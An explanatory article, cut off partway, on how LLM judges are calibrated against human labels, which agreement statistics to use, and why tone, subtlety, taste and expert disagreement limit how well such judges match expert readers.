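# Limits of calibrated LLM judges: tone, subtlety, taste and failures outside the labelled sample

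## What an LLM judge is and how it is calibrated

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to write new text. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares what other language models write. Developers use judges because models produce far more than people can read, and expert readers are slow and expensive. For example, a company with a customer-service assistant may need to grade thousands of replies each time it changes the assistant's instructions. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that their best judges in several cases matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost.

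Developers use LLM judges to score qualities that are easy to check, such as whether a reply names the right refund amount, and harder ones, such as whether it sounds cold. In a sample test from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, ordinary code checks that a refund went through, while an LLM judge decides whether the assistant showed empathy for a frustrated customer. To make a judge trustworthy on such points, developers calibrate it by collecting human labels for a sample of outputs and adjusting the judge until it agrees with the labels. A judge that matches experts on one sample may still miss failures that the sample lacked, or qualities that experts notice but cannot state as rules.

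### Rubrics, scores and comparisons

In the simplest design that Dev and colleagues tested, the judge's prompt contains a fixed instruction and a fixed scale that describes each score, along with the question and response being graded, which change every time. The written criteria are called the rubric. The model reads all this in one go and returns a score, often with a short explanation.

Developers can also show a judge two responses to the same request and ask which is better. The judge then doesn't need a fixed standard, and *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models did better at comparing than at scoring. But a comparison needs a second response, which a live product usually doesn't have, and the better response may still be bad. Most advice on calibration therefore concerns judges that score one output at a time.

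Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on testing AI products, recommend in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that an LLM judge return only pass or fail. They argue that graders using a 1-to-5 scale disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. But with pass/fail, an adequate reply and an excellent one get the same label. Husain addresses this in hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* by having the expert write a critique with each verdict. Readers of the critique can then see the difference, but the agreement figure still doesn't reflect it.

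### The calibration loop

Calibration begins with a collection of outputs. Husain and Shankar suggest gathering about 100 varied sessions and having a person read at least 30 of them unaided, continuing until new sessions stop revealing new failure modes, meaning distinct ways in which an output can be bad. Where real traffic is scarce, Husain has a language model invent user requests by combining product features, situations and types of user. For example, an irritated customer might ask about an order number that doesn't exist. The product's answers to those requests then join the pool. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. But developers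 can only make a sample representative of the failures they know how to find.

Experts then label the outputs. In one of Husain's examples, a user cannot log in and the assistant correctly points to the "Forgot Password" link. The expert fails the reply because it offers a generic fix, doesn't check for a locked account and ignores the user's frustration. A judge can learn the objection about frustration from the labelled sample only because the expert wrote it down.

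Practitioners disagree about how many labels and experts this takes. Husain and Shankar ask for 100 to 200 labelled outputs per failure mode, and they think a single trusted expert is enough for most companies. Google's web team, in Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, settles for 30 to 50 outputs but prefers three or more experts, whose majority vote becomes the label. It also has the experts check their agreement with one another before they build anything, because a judge cannot match a panel more closely than the panel's own consistency allows. (A panel here is the particular group of people whose labels serve as the standard.)

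They also disagree about when to write the rubric. The Chrome procedure has experts write it before they label. Husain and Shankar prefer to write it after reading, because they warn that reviewers with a checklist overlook problems it omits. Some evidence supports their advice. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that suggested criteria and asked for grades. The participants kept refining their criteria as they graded, and even changed grades they had already given. The researchers called this criteria drift. The study was small, but it exposed a basic problem: people discover the criteria they need for grading by doing the grading.

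The next step is to write the judge's prompt. Husain's example is a judge for Honeycomb, a software company whose product turned plain-English questions into database queries. The prompt described the query language, gave guidelines and showed worked examples with critiques by Honeycomb's expert, Phillip Carter. In one example, the request was "show me slowest trace". The product had written a query that found the longest duration but did not group the results by trace, so the user would have seen a number over time but no trace. The example included this explanation and the verdict "bad". The prompt also instructed the judge to write its own critique before giving a verdict.

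More elaborate prompts don't seem to help much. Dev and colleagues at RAND compared five methods on four sets of expert-graded responses, from school essays to biology answers. The plain single prompt did best, cutting the average scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points against baseline judges. Breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria did worse, and so did automatic prompt optimisation, which often overfitted to quirks of its synthetic examples. Their judges were models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, now well out of date, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality, and Husain and Shankar recommend one for each failure mode. This advice conflicts with the RAND result less than it seems to, because Dev and colleagues combined the sub-criteria into one score, whereas separate judges keep each verdict separate.

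The developer then compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's and revises the prompt. Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts, Carter filled in his own version, and Husain used it to improve the prompt. After three rounds, the two agreed on more than 90% of queries. Carter said the judge's explanations showed him that he "wasn't being consistent" on certain edge cases, so calibration changed the expert's judgments as well as the judge's. For *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, researchers instead revised each judge prompt until the judge was at least as strict as the human majority, which guards against leniency but allows some unfair rejections.

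Repeated revision can overfit the judge. Each time a developer changes the prompt after looking at a disagreement, some information about those outputs leaks into the judge, and after enough rounds it may do well on them and badly on new ones. Husain and Shankar therefore divide the labelled sample in three: 10 to 20% supplies examples for the prompt, 40 to 45% guides revision, and the remaining 40 to 45% stays untouched for one final test. They want 30 to 50 failing outputs in that last set where possible. The Chrome team uses only 15 to 20 fresh outputs in total. If one output in ten is bad, 20 outputs will contain about two failures, too few to estimate how many a judge will miss. Even a large final test usually draws on the same pool as the rest of the labelled sample.

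### How to measure agreement

Suppose a developer has 200 outputs, and experts fail 20 of them. The judge flags 4 of those 20 as bad and wrongly flags 4 of the 180 good ones.

| | Experts fail it | Experts pass it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags it | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Judge passes it | 16 | 176 | 192 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

**Percentage agreement** is the share of outputs on which judge and experts give the same verdict. Here it is 4 + 176 = 180 out of 200, or 90%. A judge that passed every output without reading it would also score 90%.

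**Kappa** corrects for this by accounting for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side passes an output. The experts pass 90% of outputs and the judge passes 96%, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would agree on a pass for 86.4% of outputs (0.90 × 0.96) and on a fail for 0.4% (0.10 × 0.04), making chance agreement 86.8%. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible above it, which here is (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 between human experts before a team builds a judge.

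**Sensitivity** is the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, here 4 of 20, or 20%. **Specificity** is the share of good outputs that it passes, here 176 of 180, or about 98%. These two show where the errors fall. Imagine a second judge that catches all 20 bad outputs but also flags 20 good ones. Its percentage agreement is again 90%, yet its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity 89% and its kappa about 0.62. A developer who wants to catch harmful replies would much prefer it, and percentage agreement cannot tell the two apart. (Definitions vary. Husain and Shankar also count a bad output as the "positive" case, but some statisticians count a good one, which swaps the two terms.)

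*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, found a milder version of this. Two judges agreed with a human labeller on 91.4% and 90.0% of verdicts. When they disagreed with the human, one judge tended to reject answers the human had accepted, and the other tended to do the opposite. The researchers chose the stricter judge, partly so that its errors would make their results look worse rather than better.

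**Correlation** suits scores on a scale. It measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the panel's, with 1 meaning perfect correspondence and 0 meaning none. On the 200 pass/fail verdicts it is about 0.27. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) uses kappa for categorical human labels and rank correlation for graded ones, which is a common division. Correlation ignores constant offsets, so a judge that gives every story two points more than the experts still correlates perfectly with them.

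The choice of statistic can change the conclusion about a judge. Thakur and colleagues had 13 models judge answers to trivia questions, a task on which human graders agreed almost completely. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave the tested models total scores that differed from the human scores by more than 10 points. Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, separated good judges from poor ones far better. Yet one small judge with a mediocre Scott's pi of 0.66 ranked the nine tested models almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Such a judge is useful for deciding which model is better, but unreliable for identifying which individual answers are wrong.

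### Three meanings of "calibrated"

Most practitioners call a judge calibrated when they have adjusted its prompt or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) until its verdicts match a labelled sample, as in the loop above.

Statisticians often calibrate the overall pass rate without changing the judge. In the example, the judge passes 96% of outputs and the experts pass 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's known error rates to correct the judge's pass rate to the experts'. The individual verdicts don't change, so the judge still passes the same 16 bad outputs.

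In machine learning more generally, calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this sense to judges using expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the verdicts by the judge's stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the rate of agreement with humans, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. This measure has little to do with how well a judge catches failures. If the judge in the example stated 90% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but it would still miss four bad outputs in five.

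Software tends not to separate these senses. hamel.dev's *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* uses "calibrate" for both tuning a judge and correcting its totals, and the annotation tool behind Potato's *Judge Calibration* reports agreement and confidence error side by side. Below, a calibrated judge is one whose prompt, weights or reported totals someone has adjusted to match a labelled sample, regardless of its confidence error.

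### Tone, subtlety and taste

The 16 failures that the example judge missed could be of any kind, but most of the kinds in dispute are hard to describe in a rubric. In an invented example, a woman writes to a phone company that her father has died and that bills keep arriving in his name. The company could reply, "I am sorry about your father. I have closed his account, and you will get no more bills." It could also reply, "So sorry to hear about your dad! Good news: I've closed his account, and you won't get any more bills!"

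Both replies express sympathy, solve the problem and tell her it is solved, so both pass a rubric with those three items. They differ only in **tone**, the attitude a text conveys towards its reader or subject, and most people would wince at the second.

**Subtlety** is quality or meaning that comes from what a text implies, touches on lightly or leaves out. "Good news" implies that the occasion is cheerful, though no statement in the reply is false. Part of the plainer reply's effect comes from leaving out any such phrase, and an absence is awkward to list as a criterion.

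**Taste** is trained judgement about which acceptable work is better when no stated rule decides. Suppose the company's best writer would change "I am sorry about your father" to "I am sorry to hear that your father has died". Both are acceptable. Some experienced readers would prefer the longer sentence because it is direct, and others the shorter one because it is restrained. They could all defend their choice but could not turn it into a rule for the next letter.

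### Four views of the gap

People who work with LLM judges explain the remaining gap between judges and expert readers in four partly overlapping ways. The first is that careful tuning and checking reduce a calibrated judge's errors to a level developers can accept, which makes it good enough. The second is that experts' tastes differ, so much of what looks like a judge's error is disagreement among the experts themselves. The third is that language models misjudge the same qualities in the same direction, so checking a judge against a second model does little to reveal the errors. The fourth is that agreement holds only for outputs like those labelled, so a judge's results on one sample are weak evidence of how it handles failures that the sample did not contain.

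## The view that a calibrated judge is good enough

People who hold this view compare an LLM judge with the readers a developer could hire, not with a perfect reader. Expert readers disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. For example, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists low agreement between reviewers among the known problems of academic peer review.

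A judge is also cheap enough to score every output, and it doesn't get tired. A developer who knows how often the judge errs can fix its totals with the correction Lee and colleagues proposed. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant mainly needs to know which gives more good replies, and a judge that errs equally often on both will usually pick the right version.

This view assumes that LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Many published figures seem to show this, but they measure quite different things.

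### Choosing the better of two texts

The best-known early figure for agreement between LLM judges and people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng and colleagues compared models' preferences with people's on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn test questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, according to the summary in *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). With two options and no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Zheng and colleagues also found that judges favoured longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers.

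The models of 2023 are obsolete, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest. It is also weak evidence about experts. Wang and Zhou cite a 2024 survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, which reported that judges correlate better with non-expert raters than with expert ones.

Better evidence now comes from schools. No More Marking, a company that has assessed more than 3 million pieces of writing for schools in England and Wales, shows human and AI judges two pieces at a time, asks which is better, and combines the decisions into a rank order. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by two of the company's senior staff, reports that two humans agree about 85% of the time on creative writing, and that AI judges agree with humans 82 to 83% of the time. Those percentages correspond to kappas of about 0.70 and 0.65. The comparison is fair because both figures count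 the same kind of decision.

Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that when the company split schools between human and AI judges, pupils' results correlated about as well from one session to the next under both. After each assessment, Christodoulou reads the largest disagreements and finds that most come from a human pressing the wrong button or misreading bad handwriting. If the smaller disagreements have similar causes, the AI judge is better than the 82% figure suggests.

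The company sells this service, so it has an interest in good results. The percentages also depend on which pairs the judges saw. Almost anyone can tell a fluent story from one that breaks off after three sentences, and a sample with many such pairs will produce high agreement. Taste matters most when both pieces are good, and agreement on those pairs can be poor even when the average over all pairs is high.

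Comparisons, like correlation, hide leniency. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported on research in which models gave higher marks than people. The researchers concluded that the marks did not reliably indicate student performance. This is a problem for a school that needs to know who has passed, not just how students rank.

Even No More Marking does not recommend leaving assessment to AI judges alone. Its suggested arrangement takes 10 to 15 minutes of human work, and a teacher sees every piece of writing twice. Christodoulou wants people involved so that pupils learn to write in ways that other humans appreciate.

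### Labelling short stories

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained language models to write more varied stories. They needed a judge to sort the stories by genre, tone and style, and to check basic quality. To validate the judge, they had people label 100 stories and calculated percentage agreement.

| Label | Human with human | Judge with humans |
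| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the prompt | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| No commentary outside the story | 97.6% | 95.7% |
| Complete | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| Coherent | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Genre (nine options) | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone (three options) | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style (three options) | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Average of all seven | 91.6% | 89.9% |

The overall averages are less than two points apart. The judge is slightly ahead on genre, tone and style together, at 85.4% against 84.8%, but that lead comes from genre and style. On tone, the judge is about three points behind. With only 100 stories, three points is about three stories, so neither difference means much.

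The labels are also simpler than their names suggest. "Style" records whether a story is mainly description, action or dialogue, not how good the sentences are. "Tone" can only be humorous, sombre or neutral, so the phone company's cheerful reply to the bereaved customer would probably be labelled neutral, which doesn't capture what is wrong with it. None of the seven labels measures a story's quality beyond whether it is complete and coherent.

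The two columns also make different comparisons. The human figure compares annotators with one another, while the judge's figure compares the judge with the annotators' combined verdict. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos point out that combining annotators' judgments removes some individual quirks, which may explain why the judge appears to beat people on the more subjective labels.

For example, suppose three annotators each choose the right one of two labels 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them will agree on 82% of stories (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and their majority verdict will be right 97.2% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will agree with that majority on about 88% of stories. The judge therefore appears six points better than the annotators, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fair test would compare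 the judge with each annotator separately, or compare each annotator with the majority of the others.

A separate test in the study supports the view better. Three people scored sets of stories from three training methods for quality and diversity, without using the judge's labels. They ranked the methods in the same order as the automated measures did for both quality and diversity. A developer who only wanted to pick a method would have made the same choice from the human scores as from the automated ones.

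The automated measure and people's ratings matched less closely on the size of the differences. On the automated diversity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, one method scored 0.64 and the winner 0.71. People put the same method much further behind, at 2.95 against 3.87 on a scale of 1 to 5. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people gave the method less credit for variety because its stories were poor. The judge labelled each story separately, so it could not mark the method down for variety for that reason.

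### Endorsing a score already on the page

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, trained models to reflect on and revise their own writing, using LLM judges for feedback and rewards. To check the judging, they had three models each score the same 100 responses, half creative writing and half reports, against written rubrics. Three human experts then read each model's scores and reasoning, and agreed with both in 90.3% of the evaluations overall and 89.3% of those for creative writing.

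Experts are much more likely to accept a judge's score when they are shown it than to give the same score blind. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, and a plausible explanation makes it harder to object. An expert who would have given a story a 6 may well accept a 7 that comes with good reasons.

Other figures in the study suggest that the experts were tolerant and probably often accepted two different scores for the same response. On the request-specific rubrics, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the responses an average of 0.89 out of 1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same responses 0.81, yet the experts endorsed 89% of Gemini's evaluations and 92% of DeepSeek's. Liu and colleagues could have tested this by deliberately altering some scores and counting how many of the altered scores the experts endorsed.

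The Honeycomb result has a similar weakness, because Carter could see the judge's verdicts when he gave his own.

Endorsement still has some value, because it means that experts read the judge's reasons and found few they would reject. It is arguably the right thing to measure when a team's experts review the judge's verdicts before acting on them, but it is not the right measure for a team that plans to let the judge run alone.

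### Agreement between runs of one model

Wang and Zhou report the highest figures, and in the most difficult area. Their system scores short stories on literary qualities such as emotional complexity and moral reflection. They ran it on 50 canonical stories, 30 from old pulp magazines and 20 written by language models, and reported 98.8% convergence and more than 94% agreement between raters.

Both numbers come from GPT-5-mini's scoring, with no human raters involved. The model scored each story, then reviewed its own scores over four more rounds. The 98.8% is the share of scores that changed by less than 0.3 points, on a scale of 1 to 5, between the last two rounds. A model that mostly leaves its own scores unchanged will do well on this measure whether or not the scores are right.

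The 94% agreement rate is how often a second evaluator, also GPT-5-mini, scored within half a point of the first. According to the main text, the second evaluator had no access to the first one's output, but according to the appendix, it receives that output. If the appendix is correct, the two sets of scores did not even come from independent runs.

Half a point is also a generous margin here, because the scores are close together. On the emotional scale, canonical stories averaged 4.15 and pulp stories 4.04, and most were within half a point of those averages. An evaluator that gave every human-written story a 4.1 without reading it would agree with most of the first evaluator's scores.

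The model gave almost the same average scores when it had only a story's title and author as when it had only the text. The averages differed by at most 0.05 points on each of the three groups of qualities, which raises the question of what the model was scoring. Wang and Zhou think it both analyses the text and draws on critical opinion it has absorbed. The two influences are hard to separate for a famous story by Kafka or Joyce.

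Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their agreement figure compares two LLM evaluators and that validation against professional critics "remains essential". They still conclude that the system can reach reliability comparable to expert literary criticism. Their figures show that GPT-5-mini is consistent, which is part of the case for LLM judges, but they are not evidence that critics would agree with it.

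### When a judge and journal editors prefer the same reviews

King and Worthington had an LLM judge and human experts choose between human and AI reviews of the same academic manuscripts. The 124 manuscripts came from a Harvard service that pays specialists to review drafts before journal submission. The 134 human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged which review in each pair was better.

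King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the judge preferred the same review both times. The AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, both overall and on each aspect of reviewing. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a later check in which the judge also had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

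Three former editors of leading journals then judged ten of the pairs without knowing which review was which. According to Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), they chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. The judge's conclusion had looked suspicious because one language model was praising another's writing, but the editors reached the same conclusion. This supports the view that judges are good enough. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, so the preference was not based only on polish.

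But the result shows much less about whether the judge can tell a good review from a weaker one. Because the editors preferred the AI review in almost every pair, a judge that always chose it, without reading either review, would also have agreed with them 26 times out of 30, just as passing every output scored 90% in the earlier example. Ten of the manuscripts had two human reviews. Asking the judge and the editors to choose between those would have been a harder test, because they could not have relied on obvious differences between human and machine writing.

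### How the scale changes agreement

The range of a rating scale can also affect the measured agreement between human and LLM judges. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Everyone could use fractions, so the scales differed only in their range. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

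They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. It falls when they order the items differently and, unlike ordinary correlation, also when one side scores consistently higher. Over all items, agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. Agreement varied much more between the six existing test sets that supplied the items than between the scales.

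| Test set | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

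Li and colleagues recommend 0 to 5 as the best scale on average, but the evidence is weak. Each test set supplied only 25 items, and on MT-Bench the 0-to-10 scale did best. Changing the randomness of Gemini's answers moved its agreement with the students on the 0-to-100 scale between 0.70 and 0.78, a wider range than the overall gap between the scales. The models, which included GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, are also old. Even so, choices a developer might never think to report can shift agreement by 0.05 or more, which is often as large as the gap between judges and people that researchers are trying to measure.

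The scale also affects how consistent a judge is with itself. If a judge rated each answer consistently, changing the range should only stretch or shrink its scores. This was nearly true for moral choices, where the average agreement between a model's own scores on the three scales was 0.96. On MT-Bench the average was 0.74, and the small Mistral model scored only 0.48.

The overall figure of 0.853 mostly reflects the tasks with clear answers. On MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had reported their 80%, agreement on the 0-to-5 scale was 0.517. The models' scores there were not wildly wrong. They differed from the students' by an average of 8.5% of the scale, less than on sentence similarity. But when most answers are of similar quality, a judge can be close to the right score every time and still fail to pick out the better ones. (Agreement on creativity is weak as well.)

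Human disagreement does not explain these low figures very well. On the 0-to-5 scale, the reliability of the students' average score was 0.90 for MT-Bench and 0.93 for summaries, compared with 0.63 and 0.57 for the models' average. Part of the difference arises because there were 12 students and only six models, and an average of more raters is steadier. For a single rater, the study's own formulas give a reliability of about 0.43 for a student and 0.22 for a model on MT-Bench, and 0.53 and 0.18 on summaries. One student's score was therefore a rather poor guide to another's, as supporters of LLM judges maintain, but one model's score was an even poorer guide to another model's.

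## The view that expert taste is not a single target

If one reader's score is a poor predictor of another's, a judge that disagrees with a reader is not necessarily wrong. People who hold this view argue that much of the apparent gap between judges and experts comes from the labels. Calibration usually combines several people's scores into one number, by averaging or majority vote, and then treats any difference from it as the judge's error. A developer who reports 70% agreement "with humans" should therefore say which humans, and how often they agree with each other.

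Experts disagree within a panel, and panels can also differ from one another as groups. When panels differ, no judge can match them all.

### One judge and two panels

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the same LLM judges with two panels of human raters. The data came from SummEval, which also supplied some items for the rating-scale experiment described above. It contains 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Most datasets merge their raters' scores, but SummEval keeps the two panels' scores separate.

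The judges were six versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Narayanan took the probability that the model gave to each score from 1 to 5 and used the weighted average as its rating. These are the correlations for the largest judge, with human comparisons:

| | Judge with experts | One expert with the other two | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
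| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's scores agree fairly well with the experts' scores but hardly at all with the crowd's, even when the judge is a larger model. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the others.

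To find out what the crowdworkers were responding to, Narayanan used a statistic called eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in scores that a grouping explains. Here the groups are the 16 systems:

η² = (variation between the systems' average scores) / (total variation in scores)

If the 16 systems were equally good, luck would still make their average scores differ slightly, giving an η² of about 0.009 across 1,600 summaries. The experts' scores had an η² of 0.18 to 0.34, depending on which quality they rated, so they clearly distinguished better systems from worse ones. The crowdworkers' scores had an η² of 0.006 to 0.012, which luck alone could explain. When Narayanan grouped the summaries by article instead, the crowdworkers' η² rose to between 0.11 and 0.16, where luck would give about 0.06. Their scores therefore depended partly on the article but not on which system had summarised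 it, so a judge that matched them perfectly would be useless for choosing a system.

Narayanan ruled out two explanations, summary length and a tendency to score all four qualities from one overall impression, but did not find the cause. The evidence comes from one dataset, one prompt template and one family of models, which is now old. The experts also rated everything twice and could see each other's first scores the second time, while the crowdworkers rated once and alone. SummEval reports that the experts' agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers. These are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can also treat near misses as partial agreement. In the first round, then, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did, and some of their apparent common standard came from the procedure.

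The crowd is also a strange example of differing taste, because its scores hardly reflect the quality of the summaries. The experts' scores do reflect it. On relevance, the judge matched the experts about as well as one expert matched the other two, but it matched them much less well on everything else.

### The human ceiling

The experts' own disagreement explains part of that shortfall, and a short calculation shows roughly how much. Suppose each expert's score for a summary is the sum of a shared part, T, and a personal part, E, which is independent from one expert to the next. Call their variances V_T and V_E. The correlation between two experts' scores, known as the reliability of a single rater, is then

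R₁ = V_T / (V_T + V_E)

Averaging k experts leaves the shared part unchanged but cuts the variance of the personal part to V_E / k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R_k = V_T / (V_T + V_E / k) = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

A perfect judge of the shared part would reproduce T exactly. Its correlation with the panel's average would be V_T divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √V_T and √(V_T + V_E / k), which simplifies to √R_k. This is the human ceiling, and Narayanan credits the formula to Fredrik Cumlin.

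For the experts' coherence scores, R₁ is 0.559 and k is 3, so R₃ is 1.677 / 2.118, or 0.79, and the ceiling is √0.79, or 0.89. The judge's correlation was 0.57. The experts' disagreement therefore accounts for about a quarter of the judge's shortfall from a perfect correlation (roughly 0.11 of 0.43). On relevance, where the experts agreed least, the ceiling was 0.85 and disagreement accounts for nearly two-fifths of the shortfall. These shares may be too low, because the experts had seen each other's scores. Their personal parts were probably not independent, which would make the calculated ceiling too high.

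By the same formula, the ceiling would be 0.96 for a panel of ten experts with the same R₁ and 0.75 for a single expert. But a judge calibrated to one expert can learn that person's quirks as well as the taste the experts share, and may then exceed 0.75. Companies that rely on one trusted expert often want the judge to learn those quirks.

A panel can have a high ceiling and still measure the wrong thing, because T is whatever the raters have in common. Five people who graded essays by counting the pages would agree almost perfectly. On coherence, SummEval's crowd panel had an average reliability of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91, slightly above the experts' ceiling of 0.89. A developer who had only the crowd's labels would see that the judge scored 0.03 out of a possible 0.91 and blame the judge. Narayanan recommends checking η² as well, because even a reliable panel is the wrong one if it cannot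 distinguish the systems a developer wants to compare.

### When several scores are defensible

The ceiling calculation assumes that each rater has one opinion of each output. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single rater may find several ratings reasonable, which it calls rating indeterminacy. Suppose raters are asked whether the phone company's plainer reply to the bereaved customer is warm enough. A careful reader could accept either yes or no, because the question doesn't specify how warm a phone company ought to be. If the form allows only one answer, two readers with the same opinion may tick different boxes.

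Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. Forced choices lose this information. Suppose raters are asked whether a reply is warm enough, and 40% tick "yes" and 60% tick "no". They may all be sure of their answers, or they may all think both answers are reasonable, with more of them happening to pick "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless raters have instructions for when several answers fit, such as to choose "maybe" only in those cases.

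When both answers are reasonable, a judge may choose differently from people, which can distort validation. A judge that agrees with readers about which answers are reasonable will look worse than it is if it leans towards "no" in these cases, while a judge with a poorer grasp of the question can look better if it happens to lean the same way as the readers. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On toxic comments, the usual forced-choice method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

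The 30% depends on an assumption, however, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They tried a range of values for how often someone who ticked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and the harm from forced choices grew as that rate rose. The rate among real readers is unknown. A developer could estimate it with fairly little effort, since in the simulations 100 outputs rated in both formats were enough to correct most of the problem.

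Readers can also agree about a text's qualities and still reach different verdicts, because they weigh those qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined 21 cases in which people disagreed about which of two responses was better. Seven raters agreed on 57.6% of overall verdicts, but on 92.8% of judgments about individual attributes. The second percentage is probably inflated, because two ordinary responses rarely differ on some attributes. When LLM judges in the same study chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time about harmfulness, but only 64.2% of the time about factual accuracy.

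A judge's results can depend heavily on which expert it is compared with. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, had a small Llama model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Before any tuning, the model exactly matched one expert's score 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. An exact match is a strict test and the model was weak, but a developer who had hired only one of these two experts would have rated the model very differently depending on which one they hired.

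### Expert and lay readers

Many products serve the general public, who may not want what experts want. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the two groups' preferences in literary prose in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. They recruited 28 trained writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Language models did the same task, first from a prompt with 20 sample passages. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further (fine-tuned it) on the complete books of each of 30 living authors and had it write again.

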